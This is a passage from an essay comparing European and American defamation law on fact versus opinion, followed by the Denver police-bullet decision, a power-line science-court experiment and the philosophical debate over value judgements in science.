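On the first factor, the court cited a New York case in which a judge could sue over the word "corrupt", which implied bribery or something like it, but not over "incompetent", which was too vague. On the fourth, it observed that being called corrupt by a soapbox orator is different from being called corrupt in a research monograph on corruption.

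The hardest sentence in the column to classify was a quotation from an anonymous political scientist: "Ollman has no status within the profession." Taken alone, this is a factual claim about what other people think, which one could check by asking political scientists. The majority nevertheless called it opinion, reasoning that readers would recognize it as an exaggeration because it appeared on a page where they expect strong language, in a column that also reported Ollman's nomination to an important post. Five of the eleven judges dissented at least in part. Robert Bork voted with the majority but thought that sorting statements into only "opinion" and "fact" was too crude.

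Under this test, a court could call a checkable statement opinion because of where it appeared. The Ohio court found the accusation of perjury clear and verifiable, but still called the column opinion because it ran under the words "TD Says" on the sports page, "a traditional haven for cajoling, invective, and hyperbole". After *Milkovich*, appearing on the sports page can't protect a column if readers would take it to assert something provably false.

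But the setting still affects what readers take a columnist to be asserting, so the two tests will often give the same result. Brennan pointed out that the majority had considered much the same factors as the lower courts. D.C.'s highest local court has also said that *Milkovich* leaves *Ollman*'s discussion of opinion columns intact.

### Three sentences under both tests

Suppose a newspaper prints one of these sentences in a serious article about a mayor, with no further explanation:

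| Sentence | European Court of Human Rights | US Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|
| "Mayor Jones lied under oath." | Fact. The law may require the newspaper to prove it. | Provable as false. Jones has to prove that it is false. |
| "In my opinion, Mayor Jones lied under oath." | Still a fact, since a lie can be demonstrated. | The same as the first sentence. |
| "Mayor Jones is an idiot." | Value judgement. It needs no proof, but it does need a sufficient factual basis. | Not provable as false, so Jones can't win, whatever the newspaper's reasons. |

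Both courts would treat the first two sentences alike, because adding "in my opinion" doesn't change what a transcript could show. The second sentence can be false in two ways, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Milkovich*. Jones may not have lied, or the writer may not believe that he did. Jones would normally sue over the first kind of falsehood, but proof of the second can help him show that the newspaper acted in bad faith. As a public official, he would also have to show that the newspaper knew the accusation was false or recklessly ignored whether it was.

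The two systems can still produce opposite results for the plain accusation. Suppose nobody kept a transcript and the witnesses are dead. Jones either lied or didn't, but nobody can now prove which. He wins if the newspaper must prove the accusation true, as Austrian law required, but loses in America, where he must prove it false. The Supreme Court accepted in 1986 that its rule would protect some statements that are "false, but unprovably so", because it was more worried that newspapers would be afraid to print the truth. Like the regulators of small doses of radiation, courts have to make decisions even when a factual question has no available answer, and they do so by choosing which side has the burden of proof.

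European and American courts also treat insults differently. In 1991 the Austrian journalist Gerhard Oberschlick called the politician Jörg Haider an idiot, after a speech in which Haider had said that soldiers on both sides in the Second World War fought for peace and freedom. The European Court ruled for Oberschlick in 1997, but only after considering whether Haider's speech gave him grounds for the word. One of the two dissenting judges, Matscher (1997), argued in *Case of Oberschlick v. Austria (No. 2)* that freedom of expression covers value judgements but not insults, and complained that the majority had ignored the difference. An American court would have had no reason to examine the speech, because calling Haider an idiot is not a claim that he could have proved false.

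### When the setting changes the answer

"Blackmail" can mean a crime in one article and be a figure of speech in another. The same sentence can apparently be a provable statement or a value judgement, depending on where it appears and who is reading, so one might doubt that courts are sorting statements at all.

In 2024, during an exchange of hostile songs, the rapper Kendrick Lamar called his rival Drake a "certified pedophile". Drake sued Universal Music Group, the record company that had released the song. Whether Drake has had sex with minors is a factual question, but the court's *Order Granting MTD* (2025) called the accusation "nonactionable opinion" and dismissed the case. Judge Jeannette Vargas reasoned that a listener would hear Lamar "rapping hyperbolic vituperations", as the ABA Journal's *Judge tosses Drake's suit over Kendrick Lamar's rap song* reports. According to the SDNY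 Blog, which covers federal courts in New York, the overall context was the deciding factor.

In American defamation law, "opinion" includes more than value judgements. It also covers words that would state a fact if someone said them seriously but that a reasonable audience wouldn't take that way. Courts answer the objection by saying that they classify what a speaker asserts, and that a speaker can use the same sentence to assert different things. That seems right, since someone who shouts "You're killing me!" at a comedian doesn't mean it literally.

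It is less clear how judges know what a reasonable audience would understand. A song can reach millions of people who have never heard of the feud behind it. Vargas answered that whether a statement counts as fact or opinion "cannot vary based upon the popularity" a publication achieves, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Drake's 'Not Like Us' Universal Music Defamation Suit Tossed*. Otherwise a song could be opinion when it was released and become fact once it was a hit. Drake has appealed, and Complete Music Update's *Drake says judge in defamation case didn't properly consider whether "reasonable people"* (2026) reports his argument that Vargas replaced the ordinary listener with "a rap aficionado".

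How people understand a line in a song is a factual question that a survey could investigate, but American judges usually answer it themselves. The D.C. Circuit defended this practice in *Ollman*, arguing that publishers need to be able to predict the result. However, in *Milkovich*, the seven justices in the majority and the two dissenters applied the same test to the same column and disagreed about what its readers would think. In their filing *Trump v. CNN (2026)*, President Trump's lawyers ask whether a jury should decide such questions instead.

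Trump sued CNN for calling his claims about the 2020 election the "Big Lie", a phrase he said was meant to link him with Hitler. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against him in *Donald Trump v. Cable News Network, Inc* (2025). The judges wrote that Trump's conduct was "susceptible to multiple subjective interpretations", as quoted in *Appeals Court Sides With CNN Over Trump*, and CNN's was one of them. The Vienna court had said nearly the same about Kreisky in 1979, but the journalist lost that case because he had to rule out every other interpretation. In the CNN case, that burden fell on Trump, so he lost.

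Trump's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that under *Milkovich* a pejorative label doesn't protect a false factual accusation. The argument has some force for the word "lie", because whether Trump believed his own claims is a factual question, as it was for the wrestling coach in *Milkovich* who was accused of a "big lie". It is much weaker for the comparison with Hitler, because even a complete record of what Trump knew and said wouldn't prove the comparison unfair.

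## Separating facts from values in Denver and in a power-line dispute

In 1974 Denver had to decide which bullets its police should carry, a question that mixed facts and values. The police department wanted to replace its round-nosed handgun bullets because they didn't reliably stop a wounded person from firing back. The chief recommended hollow-point bullets. According to *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018), the chief claimed that these flatten on impact, so they stop people better, penetrate less deeply and ricochet less. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups, said that hollow-points were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets and caused worse injuries. (An 1899 treaty bans expanding bullets in war, but it doesn't cover policing.) A 1974 bill was titled *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed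 ammunition by Denver Police*.

Denver held public hearings, and each side looked for ballistics experts who would support it. Policy makers ended up judging ballistics, which they weren't qualified to do, and ballistics experts made policy badly. Someone who said "We need the hollow-point" might have meant that it stops people better than other bullets, or that stopping people matters more than sparing them an injury. It was hard to tell which, because everyone was arguing for or against particular bullets.

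### Three scales for a bullet

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond and his colleague Leonard Adelman, who published their account in 1976, separated the question of values from the question of fact. They first identified the three things the policy makers cared about: how well a bullet stops someone from firing back, how likely it is to cause serious injury, and how likely it is to harm bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each. Hammond and Adelman weighted the three ratings equally, combined them and recommended the bullet with the best overall score. The police and the City Council accepted it, and it went into use.

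The experts' part of this work was largely checkable. Since September 1973, the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories had been studying police ammunition for the federal Law Enforcement Standards Laboratory (LESL). LESL's *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition* promises a model of how bullets incapacitate people and a comparison of the cartridges then on sale. Laboratory work could not have determined how much a bystander's safety should count against a police officer's.

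An invented example shows how the method keeps the two parts separate. Suppose experts rate two bullets from 0 to 10 on each scale, with higher numbers always better. A police officer puts 60% of the weight on stopping effectiveness and 20% on each of the other scales. A resident puts 20% on stopping effectiveness and 40% on each of the others. A bullet's score is the sum of its ratings, each multiplied by its weight:

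| Invented example | Bullet A | Bullet B |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping effectiveness | 9 | 5 |
| Avoiding serious injury | 3 | 7 |
| Avoiding harm to bystanders | 5 | 6 |
| Score with the officer's weights | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Score with the resident's weights | 5.0 | 6.2 |

The officer prefers A and the resident prefers B, though they accept the same six ratings. Stevenson would have called this a disagreement in attitude, and they can now measure it by comparing their weights. If the two safety scales share the remaining weight equally, A scores higher whenever stopping effectiveness gets more than about 38% of the total. The officer and the resident therefore don't have to agree on exact weights, only on whether stopping effectiveness deserves more than that. Evidence could also change the resident's mind. If new tests raised A's injury rating from 3 to 7, its score with her weights would rise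 to 6.6 and she would prefer it.

The real case was easier than this. The bullet that Hammond and Adelman recommended had more stopping effectiveness than the old one, was less likely to cause injury, and was less of a threat to bystanders. The officer, the resident, and anyone else who cared about the three scales would therefore have preferred it to the old bullet, whatever their weights. Such a bullet was possible because stopping effectiveness depends mostly on the width of the entry wound, while the danger to bystanders depends mostly on how far the bullet penetrates. The weights mattered only for choosing among the new bullets. Denver therefore shows that separating the scales can help people find an option they overlooked while arguing about the chief's proposal. It is weaker evidence that the method can settle a dispute in which every option is worse for somebody.

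Equal weights are a value judgement like any other. They treat a point on one scale as worth the same as a point on another, so the result depends on how much harm a point stands for. Dhami and Mumpower also report that the experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were "almost perfectly confounded", so a bullet that did well on one did well on the other. If so, giving each of the three scales a third of the weight came close to giving two-thirds to avoiding harm and one-third to stopping effectiveness. The City Council may well have been happy with that split, but calling the weights "equal" obscures it.

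The choice of scales also involves values. A resident who thought the police shot too many people, whatever ammunition they used, could not have expressed that view on any of the scales.

Adelman later concluded from Denver and similar projects that policy makers should be responsible for judging what ought to be and technical experts for judging what is or will be, and that an explicit calculation should combine their judgements. This assumes that experts can do their part without making value judgements of their own.

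### A referee for the power lines

In Denver, the experts only had to rate bullets. The sociologist Allan Mazur tried the harder task of getting experts who were already in dispute to agree on what they disagreed about. He describes the attempt in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, a chapter written with Marino and Becker.

In the 1970s, citizens' groups in upstate New York and Minnesota opposed new high-voltage transmission lines. They feared that the electric and magnetic fields around the lines were dangerous. They also objected that utility companies could force farmers to sell them land, and that the lines would encourage the building of nuclear power plants. In Minnesota, protesters clashed with the national guardsmen protecting the construction sites. Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, who worked at a Veterans Administration hospital in Syracuse, New York, argued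 in public hearings that the fields might be harmful, while other experts argued that they weren't.

Mazur wanted to test part of a proposal for a "science court", in which opposing experts would argue before scientifically trained judges, who would rule only on the facts. Before any hearing, a referee would have to get the two sides to state their factual claims in a form that evidence could support or refute. Nobody knew whether a referee could do this with people who disliked each other. Mazur wrote to Marino and Becker and to four experts on the other side, explained that he was nonpartisan, and asked them to help him list the disputed facts.

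Only Marino and Becker produced a list. It made three claims:

1. Fields of this kind can cause biological effects in people.
2. The fields from high-voltage lines are likely to do so.
3. Nobody can show that any of the likely effects is harmless.

Most of the experts on the other side called these claims vague and untestable, with some justification. "Biological effects" could mean almost anything, and nobody had said how probable an effect must be to count as "likely". As with small doses of radiation, no study could refute the first claim by showing that there was no effect at all.

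Mazur passed the criticisms on, and Marino and Becker rewrote their list. They now claimed that people exposed to the field of a 765,000-volt line for as little as five years would be more likely to differ from similar unexposed people in growth, in signs of stress such as blood pressure, in the working of the heart and nervous system, and in behaviour such as reaction time and short-term memory. Researchers could test this by comparing the two groups.

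Two of the four other experts found the new claims specific enough to judge, and thought they were untrue of humans. A third still found them "almost impossible to judge". He wanted a stated field strength and exposure time, and a complete list of what researchers would measure, since otherwise Marino and Becker could respond to every negative result by proposing another measurement. The fourth didn't comment.

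The experts ended up agreeing on very little. Marino and Becker had believed that one of their opponents thought weak fields could not have any biological effect, but he told Mazur that he had never held that view. The two sides had argued for about three years with almost no direct contact, which may be why the mistake lasted. They still disagreed about whether the lines harmed anyone and, to some extent, about which measurements would show it, but the list never included whether to build the lines.

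Mazur then proposed that the experts debate the revised claims, but those who thought the lines were safe refused. One called the adversarial approach "anti-science", and another called Marino's arguments "sophistic". Others worried that a science court would make Marino look more credible than he deserved, or might contradict the National Academy of Sciences and disrupt the country's electricity network. Mazur concluded that many technical controversies are mainly about political goals. He still thought a fair report on the facts would be useful to people who hadn't yet taken a side.

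Mazur called his attempt to separate the facts "largely successful". He says that he acted independently during the exchange and joined forces with Marino and Becker only afterwards, but their collaboration means that one side helped to write the account. Even so, anyone who reads both versions of the list can see the improvement.

The expert who wanted a complete list of measurements also seems to have been right. In 1979 Nancy Wertheimer and Ed Leeper reported that children in Denver who had died of cancer were more likely to have lived near wiring that carried high currents. Much of the later dispute over power lines was about childhood leukaemia, which wasn't on either list.

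### How sure is sure enough?

Philosophers had objected to this kind of project, arguing that nobody can completely separate facts from values. Mazur replied that complete separation is unnecessary. "How many cancers a year will this nuclear plant cause?" is a different question from "How many should we accept in return for the electricity?", and it is enough to keep obvious value judgements out of the answer to the first. He thought values could safely remain in factual claims if all sides shared them or if they were too subtle to affect the decision.

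But one kind of value judgement can easily affect a decision without being obvious. Marino and Becker's revised list gives 18 examples of things to measure. Suppose researchers test all 18 and accept the usual 5% risk of a false alarm on each. If the lines have no effect and the measurements are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^18, or about 60%. The researchers could bring the overall risk back to about 5% by allowing each test a risk of only 0.3%, but they would then be more likely to miss a real effect. Choosing between these risks is a value judgement that biological evidence can't settle. A family living beside the line might think it worse to miss a real effect, while the utility company might worry more about a false alarm.

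Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that every scientist faces this choice. The philosopher Richard Rudner set aside some familiar arguments for the same conclusion, such as that scientists use their values to choose what to study. Critics could reply that choosing a topic comes before science and isn't part of its method. Rudner's own argument is about the method:

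1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
3. So to accept one, a scientist has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad it would be to make a mistake.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

We would want very strong evidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison. We would accept much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a faulty buckle wouldn't kill anyone. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

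In Rudner's argument, the value judgement is about when to assert the hypothesis. The hypothesis itself is still factual, because the drug either contains a lethal amount of poison or doesn't, whatever anyone thinks of the risk.

### Leaving the decision to others

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejects the first step of Rudner's argument. He argues that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. They should say how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence, and let other people decide what to do about it.

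His main example is a batch of polio vaccine. Testers find no active virus in a sample, so the whole batch is probably, but not certainly, safe. Should they accept that it is safe? A doctor might want to give the vaccine to children, and a vet to pet monkeys. The formula for how sure one must be before executing a prisoner also applies here. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that using a contaminated batch is 999 times as bad as throwing away a good one if the patients are children, and 9 times as bad if they are monkeys. The doctor then needs to be more than 99.9% sure that the batch is safe, and the vet more than 90%. If the batch is 99% likely to be safe, the vet should use it and the doctor shouldn't.

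If the scientist reports that the hypothesis has a 99% probability, both the doctor and the vet can act on it. Simply accepting the hypothesis would mislead the doctor, and rejecting it would mislead the vet. Always applying the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone who could reasonably be less strict. The problem is worse for a law of physics, which people may use in thousands of decisions that the scientist can't foresee.

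Jeffrey's example of a frozen lake suggests that people can act on a hypothesis without first accepting it. Suppose you think the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and you would enjoy skating as much as you would hate getting wet. It makes sense to skate, even though you aren't certain the ice will hold.

This is an attractive division of labour, and it is close to what Hammond and Adelman wanted in Denver. *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge*, which Hammond co-wrote, argues that people fail to separate facts from values when they don't deal with uncertainty explicitly. But Jeffrey admitted that his proposal had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how probable a hypothesis is, given the evidence. It would also be hard to put into practice, and it doesn't look much like science as we know it. Textbooks, for example, state the laws of electromagnetism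 without adding how probable they are.

Rudner had also answered the proposal in advance. He wrote that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis is 99% probable has accepted a second hypothesis, that the probability of the first is 99%. This second hypothesis could also be mistaken, so the scientist still has to decide whether the evidence for it is strong enough.

Jeffrey replied that scientists have no more business accepting hypotheses about probabilities than any others. This is reasonable up to a point, since a skater can be fairly confident in the ice without first accepting a theory about how confident to be. But a scientist who advises a doctor has to give a probability, and the doctor will rely on it. Jeffrey considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious he faced and conceded that the difficulties might be fatal to his own view, but he didn't think they would rescue the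 view that scientists accept hypotheses.

### Tumours on a slide

The philosopher Heather Douglas thinks value judgements enter much earlier than Jeffrey allowed. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, she describes a 1978 study in which researchers gave three groups of rats different doses of dioxin, a toxic chemical, and left a fourth group unexposed. After two years they killed the rats, made slides of their livers and recorded which slides showed tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups of experts re-examined the slides and came to different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer.

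If a pathologist who is unsure about a slide sees too many tumours, dioxin will look more dangerous than it is, which may lead to needless regulation. Seeing too few makes it look safer than it is, and more people may get cancer as a result. Douglas argues that the pathologist has to consider which mistake is worse, and so makes a value judgement before there is any result to attach a probability to. The choice can have large effects, as when an industry-sponsored re-examination found fewer cancers and was used to weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

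Jeffrey could suggest that the pathologist write "60% likely to be a tumour" and carry the uncertainty through to the end of the study. Douglas answers that this is often impractical. Researchers who study causes of death, for example, often rely on death certificates, which are particularly unreliable for some rare cancers. Nobody knows exactly how often the certificates are wrong, so researchers can't correct for the errors precisely. The experts may also have disagreed about the slides partly because they disagreed about what should count as liver cancer in a rat, and a probability doesn't help with that until they settle on a definition.

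Douglas also repeats Rudner's point that an estimate of uncertainty can itself be wrong, so asking for one only moves the value judgement to the decision to accept that estimate. She writes that, to her knowledge, none of Rudner's critics have addressed this, but Jeffrey did, though only in a paragraph.

If a pathologist says 60% when 62% would have been better, few regulators will do anything different, but if the pathologist has to choose between "tumour" and "no tumour", the same small doubt can change the count. Jeffrey's proposal therefore seems to reduce the influence of scientists' values without removing it, and sometimes that may be enough for a council or a regulator.

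Jeffrey's defenders could also say that if scientists must make value judgements, somebody else should supply the values. Douglas doubts that this would work. An overseer would need to follow the research at every stage and have the power to change it, and the scientists are often the only people who know where an error could occur. When physicists wondered before the first atomic test whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, it took another physicist, Hans Bethe, to work out that the chance was tiny. Leaving the interpretation to officials would be no better, since few can read a liver slide or a set of temperature records.

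Douglas thinks values can help decide how much evidence a claim needs, but can't take the place of evidence. A pathologist who worries about cancer may reasonably call a doubtful slide a tumour, but not a clearly healthy one. The pathologist's values don't change the evidence, so Rudner's argument doesn't support the idea that the number of tumours is a matter of opinion.

Not everyone accepts even this limited role for values. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, defends value-neutral risk assessment. He objects that the argument from the consequences of error assumes that risk assessors mainly test hypotheses, which he thinks is a poor description of what they do and a poor guide to what they should do. *The Myth of Objective Scientists*, a review of Douglas's work in Issues in Science and Technology, complains that she conflates scientific and political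 judgements.

Scientists have also disagreed about separating facts from values. In 2013 the European Commission was reviewing its policy on chemicals that interfere with hormones. Pelley (2014) recounts in *Science and Policy* that eighteen scientists published an editorial attacking the reasoning in a Commission report, and more than 70 researchers responded. Some of them called for a clearer separation between science and policy. A later commentary argued instead that values influence all research and that scientists should declare theirs.

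### When the experts are cautious

If Douglas is right, Denver's ballistics experts may have made value judgements too. In the invented example, suppose the expert who gave bullet A an injury rating of 3 thought anything from 3 to 5 was reasonable, and chose 3 because it seemed worse to underestimate an injury than to overestimate one. With equal weights, A scores about 5.7 and loses to B, which scores 6. If the expert had chosen 5, A would have scored 6.3 and won. The expert's caution would have decided which bullet won, but the council would have taken the rating as a fact about ballistics.

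The council would also be counting the same concern twice. It has already decided how much injuries matter by giving them a third of the weight, and the expert has added to that by shading the rating. For this method, at least, Jeffrey's advice seems better than Rudner's. The expert should say "between 3 and 5" and let the council decide how cautious to be.

The council can then do the calculation with both ratings. The officer prefers A with either rating and the resident prefers B with either, so neither needs to know how cautious the expert was. Only someone whose weights are close to equal needs to know that. A regulator could do the same with the dioxin slides by working out which water standard each group's count would imply. If every count led to the same standard, the pathologists' values would be too subtle to affect the decision, and Mazur could safely ignore them. If the counts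 led to different standards, the regulator would have to decide which mistake was worse, and ought to do so openly.

Douglas would go further and involve the public in the analysis itself. In *Inserting the Public into Science* (2005), she argues that the values scientists use in work that informs policy should reflect the public's values, and looks at ways for citizens to influence technical judgements as experts make them. That would suit decisions too early or too technical to appear as a range of ratings, such as which tests to run on a bullet. But citizens also disagree about values. The officer and the resident, who weighted the bullets differently, would also give the pathologist different instructions.
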